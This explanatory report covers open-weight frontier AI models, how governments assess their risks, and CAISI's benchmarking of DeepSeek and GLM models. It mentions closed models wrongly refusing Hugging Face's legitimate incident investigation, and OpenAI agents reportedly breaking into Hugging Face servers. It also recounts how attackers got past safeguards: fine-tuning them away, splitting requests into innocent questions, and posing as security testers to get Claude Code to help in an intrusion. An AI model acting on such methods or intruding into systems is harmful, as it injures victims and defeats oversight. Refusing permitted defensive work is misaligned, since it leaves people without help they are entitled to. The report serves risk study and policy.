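# Open-weight frontier AI models: how governments can assess and monitor their risks, and whether developers should have to share information

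## What is an open-weight frontier model, and why is it hard to oversee?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download the model, run it and change it. Most of the best-known AI systems, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on closed models, whose weights stay on computers that the company controls. Users send requests to those computers through an app or a website.

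Frontier models are the most capable models at a given date. In late 2026 the best are closed, but the strongest open-weight models are months rather than years behind, according to the comparison in Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* The gap is small enough for governments to ask of both kinds whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, and what anyone could do about it. Most open-weight models are far too weak to raise these concerns. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) therefore limits its proposals to open models that approach or match the frontier in the areas relevant to risk.

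### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

A language model is a long calculation that takes in text and produces more text. The weights are numbers used in that calculation. During training, a computer works through an enormous body of writing and adjusts the weights until the output becomes useful. What the model learns about grammar, chemistry or programming is stored in the weights, so whoever has the weights has the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in November 2026, has about 2.8 trillion weights, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Stored at one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes, which is slow to download but fits on an ordinary external hard drive.

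Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by the estimate of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples, costs a small fraction of that. It can teach a model to write medical notes, for instance, or to handle a language that the original developer neglected. Developers also use further training to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and other people can use it to remove those refusals.

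Training a model to refuse harmful requests is a model-level safeguard, because the refusal behavior is stored in the weights. Companies that host their models add system-level safeguards: filters that check each request and answer, checks on who holds an account, and monitoring for patterns of abuse. Someone who downloads the weights gets none of these system-level safeguards and can also remove the refusal behavior.

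A developer who means to publish a model's weights has to build any protection into the model beforehand. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot tried this by cutting hacking data before it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. By Moonshot's own figures, the published version solves 81 percent of a set of hard security problems, against 90.5 percent for an unrestricted version, a real but modest reduction.

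### From hosted access to full release

AI models vary in how open they are. A company can keep a model entirely to itself, as Google did with Flamingo, let people use it through one application, or open an API, an interface through which other firms' software sends requests to the model. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model through the interface while the weights stay on the company's servers; Bengio and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example. All of these arrangements count as closed. A model is open-weight if the developer offers its weights for download, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. A few projects also publish their training code and training data, as a public consortium in Switzerland did with a national model that it trained on public supercomputers.

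Most open-weight models are not open source, although newspapers and companies often use that term for every downloadable model. The term comes from software, where it means that anyone may read, alter and reuse a program's source code for any purpose. Most open-weight models fall short because their developers withhold the data and code that produced the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the account of training data called for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source.

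An open-weight model's licence can also be more restrictive than an open-source licence. Open-source licences do not normally discriminate by size of business, but Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro does. It lets people use, modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model, with two conditions for larger businesses. A company that sells access to the model as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must first sign an agreement with Moonshot. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name.

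The distinction matters for oversight as well as terminology. An outsider who has the weights can learn a good deal about what a model does, but cannot repeat the training and has no record of what went into it.

### Three controls that end with publication

In early June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to block non-Americans from its most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that Anthropic took both models offline because screening every user looked too complicated. Anthropic was therefore able to obey the order. If a government had sent Moonshot a similar order about Kimi K3.1 Pro a week after the weights came out, Moonshot could have shut down its own website and API, but every copy on someone else's machine would have kept working.

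The first thing a developer loses when it releases a model's weights is control over who can use the model. A company that hosts its model can require a name and a payment card, block whole countries, or limit a sensitive version to customers it has vetted. Shortly after the Anthropic order, OpenAI agreed to let the US government approve each customer for its new GPT-5.6. Nobody vets the people who download open weights in this way. The licence still applies to them, but it restrains only those who respect it or whom a court can reach.

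The developer also cannot see what people do with a downloaded model, because it sends nothing back. Requests to a hosted model pass through the company's computers, where staff can notice that one account keeps asking for the pieces of an attack and close that account. Tse and colleagues write that the developer of an open-weight model cannot watch how others deploy it, detect patterns of abuse, or trace a particular misuse to its source.

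Open-weight models are also harder to fix. If a hosted model turns out to have a dangerous flaw, the company can replace it for everyone at once. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch. Websites that distribute models, of which Hugging Face is the best known, can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues regard that as a significant obstacle for casual wrongdoers. But a determined wrongdoer needs only one copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere, so nobody can undo the release of a model's weights.

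Two facts make this problem a little less severe. First, running the largest models takes costly servers and people who know how to operate them, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of frontier open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Second, many users rent the model from a company that hosts it instead of downloading it themselves. In mid-November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis listed eighteen services that offered Kimi K3.1 Pro, including Moonshot's own, in *开放权重模型比较*, the Chinese edition of its comparison of open-weight models. Such hosts can filter and monitor their customers just as Anthropic can. But a customer who dislikes one host's rules can try another or, with enough money, run the model independently.

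### Why developers and users want open weights

Open release has substantial benefits, which governments have acknowledged. *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a 2024 report from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, discusses them alongside the risks.

Outsiders can check a developer's claims against the model itself. Testers who simulate attacks can use the same tools as real attackers, which a closed interface rarely permits. Some safety research depends on open weights because researchers need to examine them to study what happens inside a model. Open weights allow more people to look for flaws, though they don't guarantee that anyone will find a given one.

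A hospital or a bank can run an open-weight model on its own premises and send no data to anyone. Amazon built its new open model, Ergo, for companies that want to stop giving their prompts and data to a model vendor, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Enters the Open Model Race With Ergo*. The same arrangement can hide misuse, because a criminal can also run a model privately, without breaking any rule to keep that use hidden.

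Open models also tend to be cheap. The Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026) put DeepSeek's lowest charge at 15 cents per million tokens of input, compared with $2 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A token is a short piece of text, on average slightly less than an English word. These prices are for hosted use. Companies that run a model themselves pay for the machines, and in a survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, developers named infrastructure and computing costs as an obstacle more often than anything else.

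People who defend computer networks can adapt an open model and run it on their own systems when they hunt for weaknesses or respond to a break-in, without waiting for a supplier's permission.

That independence has a wider appeal. When Anthropic withdrew its two models in June, customers who had built products on them lost access through no fault of their own, and Dawn found entrepreneurs who concluded that they needed an open alternative. Governments outside the United States can reason the same way. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet People's Daily, presents open weights as a way for developing nations to get frontier capabilities at low cost. Beijing has an obvious interest in that argument, but Bengio and colleagues make much the same point about low-resource regions.

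### Who publishes the leading models

Most of the leading open-weight models come from China. The table shows the top eight models on Artificial Analysis's mid-November list and their scores on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of knowledge, reasoning, programming and office work.

| Developer | Home country | Model | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 46 |
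| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 33 |
| Z.ai (also called Zhipu) | China | GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 32 |
| Thinking Machines | United States | Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion | 31 |
| Xiaomi | China | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1 trillion | 30 |
| InclusionAI | China | Ling 3.1 Flash | 560 billion | 30 |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Large 4 | 1.1 trillion | 26 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 20 |

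Kimi scores well above the other models. Size only partly explains the ranking, since Mistral's model has about twice as many weights as DeepSeek's but scores lower.

American companies tried to catch up in the second half of 2026. Amazon released the weights of Ergo on 1 December, and Raschka ranked it first among US open-weight models two days later. Nvidia and the start-up Reflection had released open models for businesses in the autumn, but both scored below every model in the table. Meta, once the loudest Western advocate of open release, had stepped back from it by early summer but released an open-weight model called Muse Glimmer in August. OpenAI had released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight models since 2019, in August 2025.

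Usage figures are consistent with the rankings. OpenRouter passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose. By Mozilla's count, eight of the ten models that handled the most text there in August 2026 had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. OpenRouter's customers are developers who like to compare models, so its figures overstate how far open models have displaced closed ones in the wider market. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reported that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face over a year. The developer of the next important open model will therefore probably be a company based outside the US, the UK and the EU.

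### The government testers

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is responsible for examining such models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025.

Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a body within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. The British government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025.

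In one respect, an open-weight model is the easiest kind for these institutes to examine. They can download the weights, remove the safeguards, fine-tune the model for the most harmful purpose they can think of and run it as often as they like, without asking or telling the developer. Their testing of a closed model depends on whatever access the company grants.

Open-weight models are hard to oversee because of when governments can test them. Moonshot AI offered its new model through its own services from 23 October and promised to release the weights by 4 November (*Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). During those twelve days, outsiders could query the hosted model, and Moonshot could still have decided to withhold the weights. But governments could not test how the model would behave after someone altered it unless Moonshot gave them access. From 4 November any government could run that test, but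 the release could not be undone, whatever the test showed.

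## How much risk does releasing the weights add?

Suppose a government downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro, strips out its safeguards and finds that it can help someone break into a company's network. The test shows what the model can do, but not whether publishing the weights made break-ins more likely, because hackers may already have had equally good tools. A release's marginal risk is the harm it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible.

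The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* says experts broadly agreed that this was the right way to judge openness. Measurements have been slower to arrive, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is still unclear how much risk open-weight models will add compared with closed ones.

### The six steps

The method comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The 25 authors included university researchers and staff of Meta and Hugging Face, which had a stake in open release. They adapted a routine from computer security and applied it to one kind of misuse at a time:

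1. Name the threat. Analysts should say who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. "Cyberattacks" is too broad, because a lone hacker and a state agency work differently.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models. Criminals sent targeted scam emails long before language models could write them.
3. List the existing defences. Email filters catch many scams, whether a person or a model wrote them.
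4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. A model that repeats biology from Wikipedia adds nothing to what Wikipedia already offers.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk. Defenders adapt, sometimes by using the same models.
6. State the assumptions, for instance about how quickly models will improve or become cheaper to run.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They concluded that none of the six had shown that open models increased the risk of misuse, but did not conclude that the studies were wrong.

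They then assessed two threats themselves. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had free tools for the job and defenders could use language models too. But they judged the marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable. Anyone can fine-tune an open image generator to depict a particular person, and people with no special skill can then run it on a laptop. The operator of a closed generator can at least try to block such requests.

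Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method covers only known threats and leaves out the benefits of a release and the downsides of withholding it. The method alone therefore cannot determine whether a developer should release the weights.

### A formula for added harm

A simple formula captures the central comparison:

added harm = number of would-be attackers × rise in each attacker's chance of success × harm per successful attack

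In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 people try to break into hospital networks each year. Without AI, 1 percent of them succeed, and a newly published model would raise that to 3 percent. If each break-in costs $2 million, the 20 additional break-ins would add $40 million of harm a year.

The formula treats the number of attackers as fixed, but releasing the model could attract more. If 500 more people tried, there would be 45 break-ins instead of 10, and the added harm would be $70 million. The added harm can also be negative. If hospitals used the model to find and fix their own flaws, and only 0.8 percent of the original 1,000 attackers then succeeded, the release would prevent two break-ins a year.

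Open models help defenders in practice. After OpenAI's agents broke into its servers in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Closed models had refused to help because their safeguards wrongly flagged the investigation as an attack.

Suppose ten people want to cause a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion, and a model raises each one's annual chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. The added expected harm is $100 million a year, more than in any version of the hospital example. No experiment could detect a change that small, so estimates of the added risk of the worst harms depend on expert guesses.

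### Compared with what?

The hospital example compared the new model with no AI at all. Comparing it with other baselines gives very different estimates of the added risk. The table uses the same 1,000 attackers, 3 percent success rate with the new model and $2 million cost. All its numbers are again invented.

| What attackers would otherwise use | Their success rate | Break-ins added by the new model | Added harm |
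|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1% | 20 | $40 million |
| Closed models with safeguards on | 1.5% | 15 | $30 million |
| Existing open models | 2.8% | 2 | $4 million |

The no-AI baseline measures how much AI helps attackers overall. It is a poor measure of the risk one release adds if similar models are already available. For a developer deciding whether to host a model or publish it, a comparison with closed models is valid only if attackers have no good open alternative. In the example they have one, so keeping the new model closed would prevent at most two break-ins.

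Closed models also give criminals some help, which is part of the baseline for measuring the risk that open weights add. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and Dubois (2026) of UK AISI had experts judge whether models gave criminals usable help beyond what they could find on the web. Models with their safeguards in place gave little unless the researchers used advanced tricks, though they gave more when the researchers split a criminal request into innocent-looking questions. The most useful answers came from two open-weight models that had been fine-tuned to remove their safeguards. These two models therefore offer criminals more than the web and a safeguarded model do, but either one may add nothing for a criminal who already has the other.

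Developers also choose baselines. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI compared them with closed models and with three open ones, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI's paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that the company gave this comparison more weight than in earlier releases because it could do so little once the weights were published. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss for misuse but tested the other open models as published, which would tend to exaggerate the risk gpt-oss added.

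*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge, and that DeepSeek's and Moonshot's open models did about as well. The best models came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. On this test, gpt-oss therefore added little beyond what its open rivals offered, though compared with a world without AI, it made close to expert-level answers available to anyone.

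Moonshot picked a more permissive baseline for Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), the company said it aims not to publish weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier includes closed models, a release could meet this standard and still give everyone an ability that only vetted customers had before.

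Many developers do not compare their models with existing tools. Tse and colleagues, who recommend this marginal-risk method, concede that most evaluations still do not make the comparison systematically.

### How small increases add up

Existing open models are the most realistic baseline for judging how much risk a single release adds, but each released model becomes part of the baseline for the next.

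If ten releases in a row each raised the total risk by 5 percent, every developer could truthfully say that its own model added little. But the increases would compound, leaving the total risk about 63 percent higher than before the first release (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). After fifteen such releases, it would have more than doubled.

Bengio and colleagues make the same point without figures in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They warn that small increases in risk can compound into a substantial rise in total risk, even if each release looks acceptable. They add that it is hard to estimate how a model will change risk after release, because that depends on where and how people use it.

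The 63 percent figure is an illustration and could be far too high or too low. It assumes that every release goes beyond what was already available, whereas many new models only match an older rival. It also assumes that defences don't improve. If defenders cut the risk by 5 percent after each release, the total would end slightly below its starting point.

One remedy is to fix the baseline at a date, say January 2025, and compare every later model with what existed then. The objection is that this attributes harm that was already possible to the new release. In the example, the tenth developer would appear responsible for the whole 63 percent increase in risk, even though the risk would still have risen by 55 percent if it had withheld its model.

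The objection is sound for a decision about one model, because a government should know what blocking that model would achieve. But it does not answer the accumulation problem. A policy covering all ten releases could have prevented the entire increase, even though no developer could have done so alone. A government can detect that increase only if it keeps a fixed baseline as well as the moving one.

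### A trial with laboratory novices

The rise in an attacker's chance of success is the term in the formula that researchers most need to measure. The largest experiment on this in biology is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Its participants did laboratory work, whereas most earlier studies had asked people to plan experiments or look up information.

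The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants received safety training but no instructions for the experiments, and had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who scored the results did not know who had used AI.

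The tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, but with only nine successes in total, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters and with AI more than doubling them.

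Other results lean towards a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the other group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When they pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. However, both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

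The researchers had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to complete the core sequence, but the tasks proved much harder. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It was far too small to detect one of the 5 percent steps in the accumulation example. A trial would need roughly 90,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 6.93 percent. A developer could therefore run a far larger study than this one, find no significant difference, and still have added to the risk.

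Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial used only closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4 and o3 at the start and GPT-5 from August. The models ran without the companies' safety filters, which made them somewhat like open models whose safeguards someone has removed. By late 2026 they were more than a year old, and the best open-weight models had probably caught up with them. The trial is therefore a rough guide to what a novice could have done with an open model in 2026, though it doesn't cover anyone who retrains the model for the purpose. Hong and colleagues caution against reading it as a worst case. The trial also compared people who had AI with people who didn't, so even a clear benefit would not have shown how much risk one more release adds.

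### Misuse on record

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used an open model to automate the search for software flaws. By mid-2026, investigators had found attackers trying something close to this.

*Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) reports a case from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. A hacker in Zhuhai, China, connected a DeepSeek model to Hermes Agent, an open-source program that lets a model carry out tasks by itself. When the agent's first attempts failed, it looked through ten families of products for known flaws, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for ways to exploit them and picked more promising targets. The three autonomous break-in attempts that Unit 42 listed all failed, two of them because the targets required a login.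 Working by hand, the hacker stole data through a flaw in a Citrix product but never fully compromised an intended target.

Unit 42 said that AI had greatly increased the speed and scale of the hacker's campaigns. The flaws were already public, and a competent person could have found them with a search engine. In terms of the formula, the model mainly let one person make more attempts, rather than giving that person new skills.

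In August 2026, the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 gave Bloomberg a broader account, which NDTV republished as *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. TeamT5 obtained scripts and logs showing hackers linked to the Chinese government using DeepSeek throughout their operations. One group wrote attack code with it, and another used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. The firm said state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began to use AI. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other causes, such as new orders or more staff, could explain part of the rise.

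TeamT5 also found that attackers do not always choose the most capable model. Attackers liked DeepSeek because it was cheap and customizable and had weak safeguards against hacking. The firm had recorded no incident with Moonshot's stronger Kimi K3, which it believed cost too much for hackers to run. This deterrent will weaken if running costs fall.

It is hard to say how much of this misuse resulted from open weights. Neither account establishes whether the attackers ran DeepSeek's weights themselves or used a hosted service. If they used DeepSeek's own service, the failure was in how the company policed it. Attackers also used closed models. TeamT5 told Bloomberg that one group had posed as an engineer running a security test to persuade Anthropic's Claude Code to help it move through a Taiwanese technology company's systems. Some of the attackers would presumably have used another model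 if DeepSeek had never published its weights.

The public record is also skewed towards closed models, because their operators can see what customers do. According to CBS News, Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and said it had banned and reported the accounts.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) says that no one has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warns against treating that absence as evidence of safety. The absence is still weak evidence, because a catastrophe would probably have come to light, so the models released so far have not made one easy. But the record mostly covers models weaker than those of late 2026, and it would miss failed attempts and ordinary crimes that nobody traced to a model.

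## How can a government measure what an open-weight model can do?

A government can download an open-weight model, set it hundreds of tasks and count how many it completes. CAISI has done this with several Chinese models since 2025. Its reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (July 2026) describe the method in enough detail to follow. After publishing them, the centre was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

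### From the download to the test results

CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro by running the weights on cloud servers it controlled. It did the same with GLM-5.2, after downloading the weights from Hugging Face. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the testers did not test the model through Z.ai's own service or other hosting companies, because those services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. Running the model privately also keeps the test questions from the developer, who could otherwise record them and train its next model on them.

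Testing an open-weight model takes a lot of computing power at short notice. Hansen reports in *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* that in February 2026 NIST sought companies that could get newly released open models running quickly, expand capacity fast and keep none of the data.

Large models are easy to set up wrongly, and a badly configured model looks weaker than it is. When CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai supplies for GLM-5.2, the model's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10 percent. CAISI therefore uses the developer's recommended settings, then repeats a test for which the developer has published a score. A matching score suggests that the model is running as its developer intended. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI repeated GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

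CAISI then tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on its main suite of nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. They covered hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI committed to the suite beforehand, so it could not later drop a benchmark that DeepSeek did well on.

Some of the benchmarks are ordinary exams. In others the model works as an agent, running commands on a computer, reading the results and trying again. CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of 285 hard "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text. In PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published, the model gets a working software tool and has to rewrite it in another programming language.

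An agent could go on trying for days, so CAISI sets a budget for each task. It counts the budget in weighted tokens:

weighted tokens = output tokens + 0.23 × unique input tokens + 0.02 × total input tokens

An agent rereads much of its earlier work at every step, and the small third weight keeps this rereading from quickly using up the budget. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens, takes in 400,000 tokens of new material and, including rereading, processes 20 million tokens of input. It has used 200,000 + 92,000 + 400,000 = 692,000 weighted tokens. The limit was 1 million for PortBench and the security puzzles, and 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software bugs to fix.

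### What a 460-point gap means

CAISI combines the nine results using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the questions' difficulty together. Here the students are AI models and the questions are benchmark tasks. A simple average would be misleading, because one more correct answer in a school mathematics contest is worth less than one more solved security puzzle.

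In the one-parameter version, each model has a single capability and each task a single difficulty:

chance of success = σ(capability − difficulty), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it. A computer searches for the capabilities and difficulties that best fit the actual successes and failures. In the May report, these came from 35 models and 16 benchmarks. Because the method estimates how hard each task is, it can compare models that were not all tested on the same tasks.

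CAISI then stretches the scale so that 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an 80 percent chance means odds of 4 to 1. On the stretched scale, the formula becomes:

odds of success = 10^((capability − difficulty) / 400)

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times DeepSeek's (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). If DeepSeek solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's are about 14 to 1, or a 93 percent chance. If DeepSeek solves a task one time in ten, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 61 percent of the time.

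The difference looks smaller in benchmark percentages, because most benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. If DeepSeek solves three tasks 99, 50 and 1 percent of the time, the formula gives GPT-5.5 chances of 99.9, 93 and 12 percent. DeepSeek then averages 50 percent and GPT-5.5 averages 69 percent, and the odds for those averages differ only by a factor of about two.

CAISI gives each of the two scores a margin of error of plus or minus 28 points. If the errors are independent, the gap is between roughly 420 and 500 points, and the factor of 14 could be between 11 and 18. These margins do not account for the choice of benchmarks, which matters more.

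The one-parameter model also assumes that an AI model good at one kind of task is equally good at the others. CAISI says it chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well. It found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025. But when it fitted a separate statistical model to the hacking tests, it found that GLM-5.2 was level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026. A government worried about cyberattacks should therefore look at the separate hacking score.

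### DeepSeek's tests and CAISI's tests

DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. These are the percentages from CAISI's report, with the widest gaps between DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 at the top:

| Benchmark | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
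| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 32 (estimated) | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench (unpublished) | Software | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Abstract puzzles | 46 | no result | 63 | 79 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74 | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96 | 92 | 94 | 99 |
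| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97 | 90 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 93 | 95 | 96 |
| Combined score | | 800 | 749 | 999 | 1,260 |

CAISI's results on the bottom six benchmarks support DeepSeek's claim. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of them and came within a point of it on another. Most of the disagreement comes from the top three benchmarks, which DeepSeek's technical report did not include.

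Two of those three use questions that the public cannot see. A model can do well on a published test because the questions, or similar ones, were in its training data. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds tests with CAISSI, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests and that governments need their own (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). Scale has a commercial interest in saying so, but the problem is real. A developer can also leave out the tests on which its model did badly.

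The table does not prove that DeepSeek trained on test questions. The widest gap is on the security puzzles, which come from a public website. GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, drops from 73 percent on the public SWE-Bench Verified to 41 percent on the unpublished PortBench, and DeepSeek drops by nearly the same amount, so PortBench may just be harder. CAISI would need published and unpublished questions of the same kind to separate memorization from difficulty.

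### The argument over the DeepSeek score

The most detailed outside criticism came from Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, an issue of their newsletter on open models. They traced the large gap to the same three benchmarks. They objected that CAISI ran only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond on DeepSeek and estimated the rest, that outsiders cannot inspect PortBench, and that CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboards.

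The complaint about scoring is the weakest, because CAISI used the same rule for every model it compared. Estimating a result from part of a test is a normal use of item response theory, though it makes the 32 percent figure less certain than a full run would. Because PortBench is secret, outsiders can't check whether its tasks are fair, but publishing the tasks would let developers train on them.

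The weighting matters more than any of these. CAISI gives the five subjects equal weight, and splits each subject's weight equally among its benchmarks. For the nine benchmarks in the table, this rule gives CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 a fifth of the weight each and PortBench a tenth, so half the weight falls on the three benchmarks where DeepSeek did worst. Someone who cared mainly about science and mathematics could rate DeepSeek much higher from the same results.

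Even so, dropping the three tests would be a mistake. Nearly every model scores above 90 percent on the other six, so they do little to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. On them, GPT-5.4 mini comes within six points of Opus 4.6, a far stronger model by CAISI's combined score.

Brand and Lambert also objected to how CAISI ran the agents. It gave every model the same basic program for issuing commands, but programmers use more elaborate ones, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and developers train their models to work with these. Brand and Lambert pointed out that results from such simple setups suggest AI cannot yet translate an application from one programming language to another, although somebody had just used AI to do this for Bun, a widely used software tool, in a change of about a million lines.

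CAISI uses the uniform setup to make results comparable. Its July assessment of GLM-5.2 does not mention the criticism. It keeps the same basic agent and the estimated figure for DeepSeek, but does not report ARC-AGI-2 results. An appendix explains the statistics more fully than the May report did.

A better setup would probably raise every model's score, but it is hard to know which model's would rise most. The two critics disagree about this. Brand thinks the best open models are close to the closed ones, while Lambert thinks the closed ones are further ahead.

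A test from November 2026 suggests that the setup can even reverse the models' ranking. The Israeli company A Security ran seven models in turn in its own system of four cooperating agents to look for flaws planted in newly built web applications, which no model could have seen in training. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of the flaws in every run and GLM-5.3 found 86 percent. None of the five closed models, from Google, OpenAI and xAI, found more than 86 percent. Each test environment held only 14 flaws, so the difference between 86 and 93 percent is one flaw. The company left out Anthropic's models, and finding flaws in web applications may be too easy to separate the best models from the rest.

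### What CAISI found in GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at that time. GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent on PortBench, well below Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, although Z.ai had claimed that its programming ability was between that of the newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

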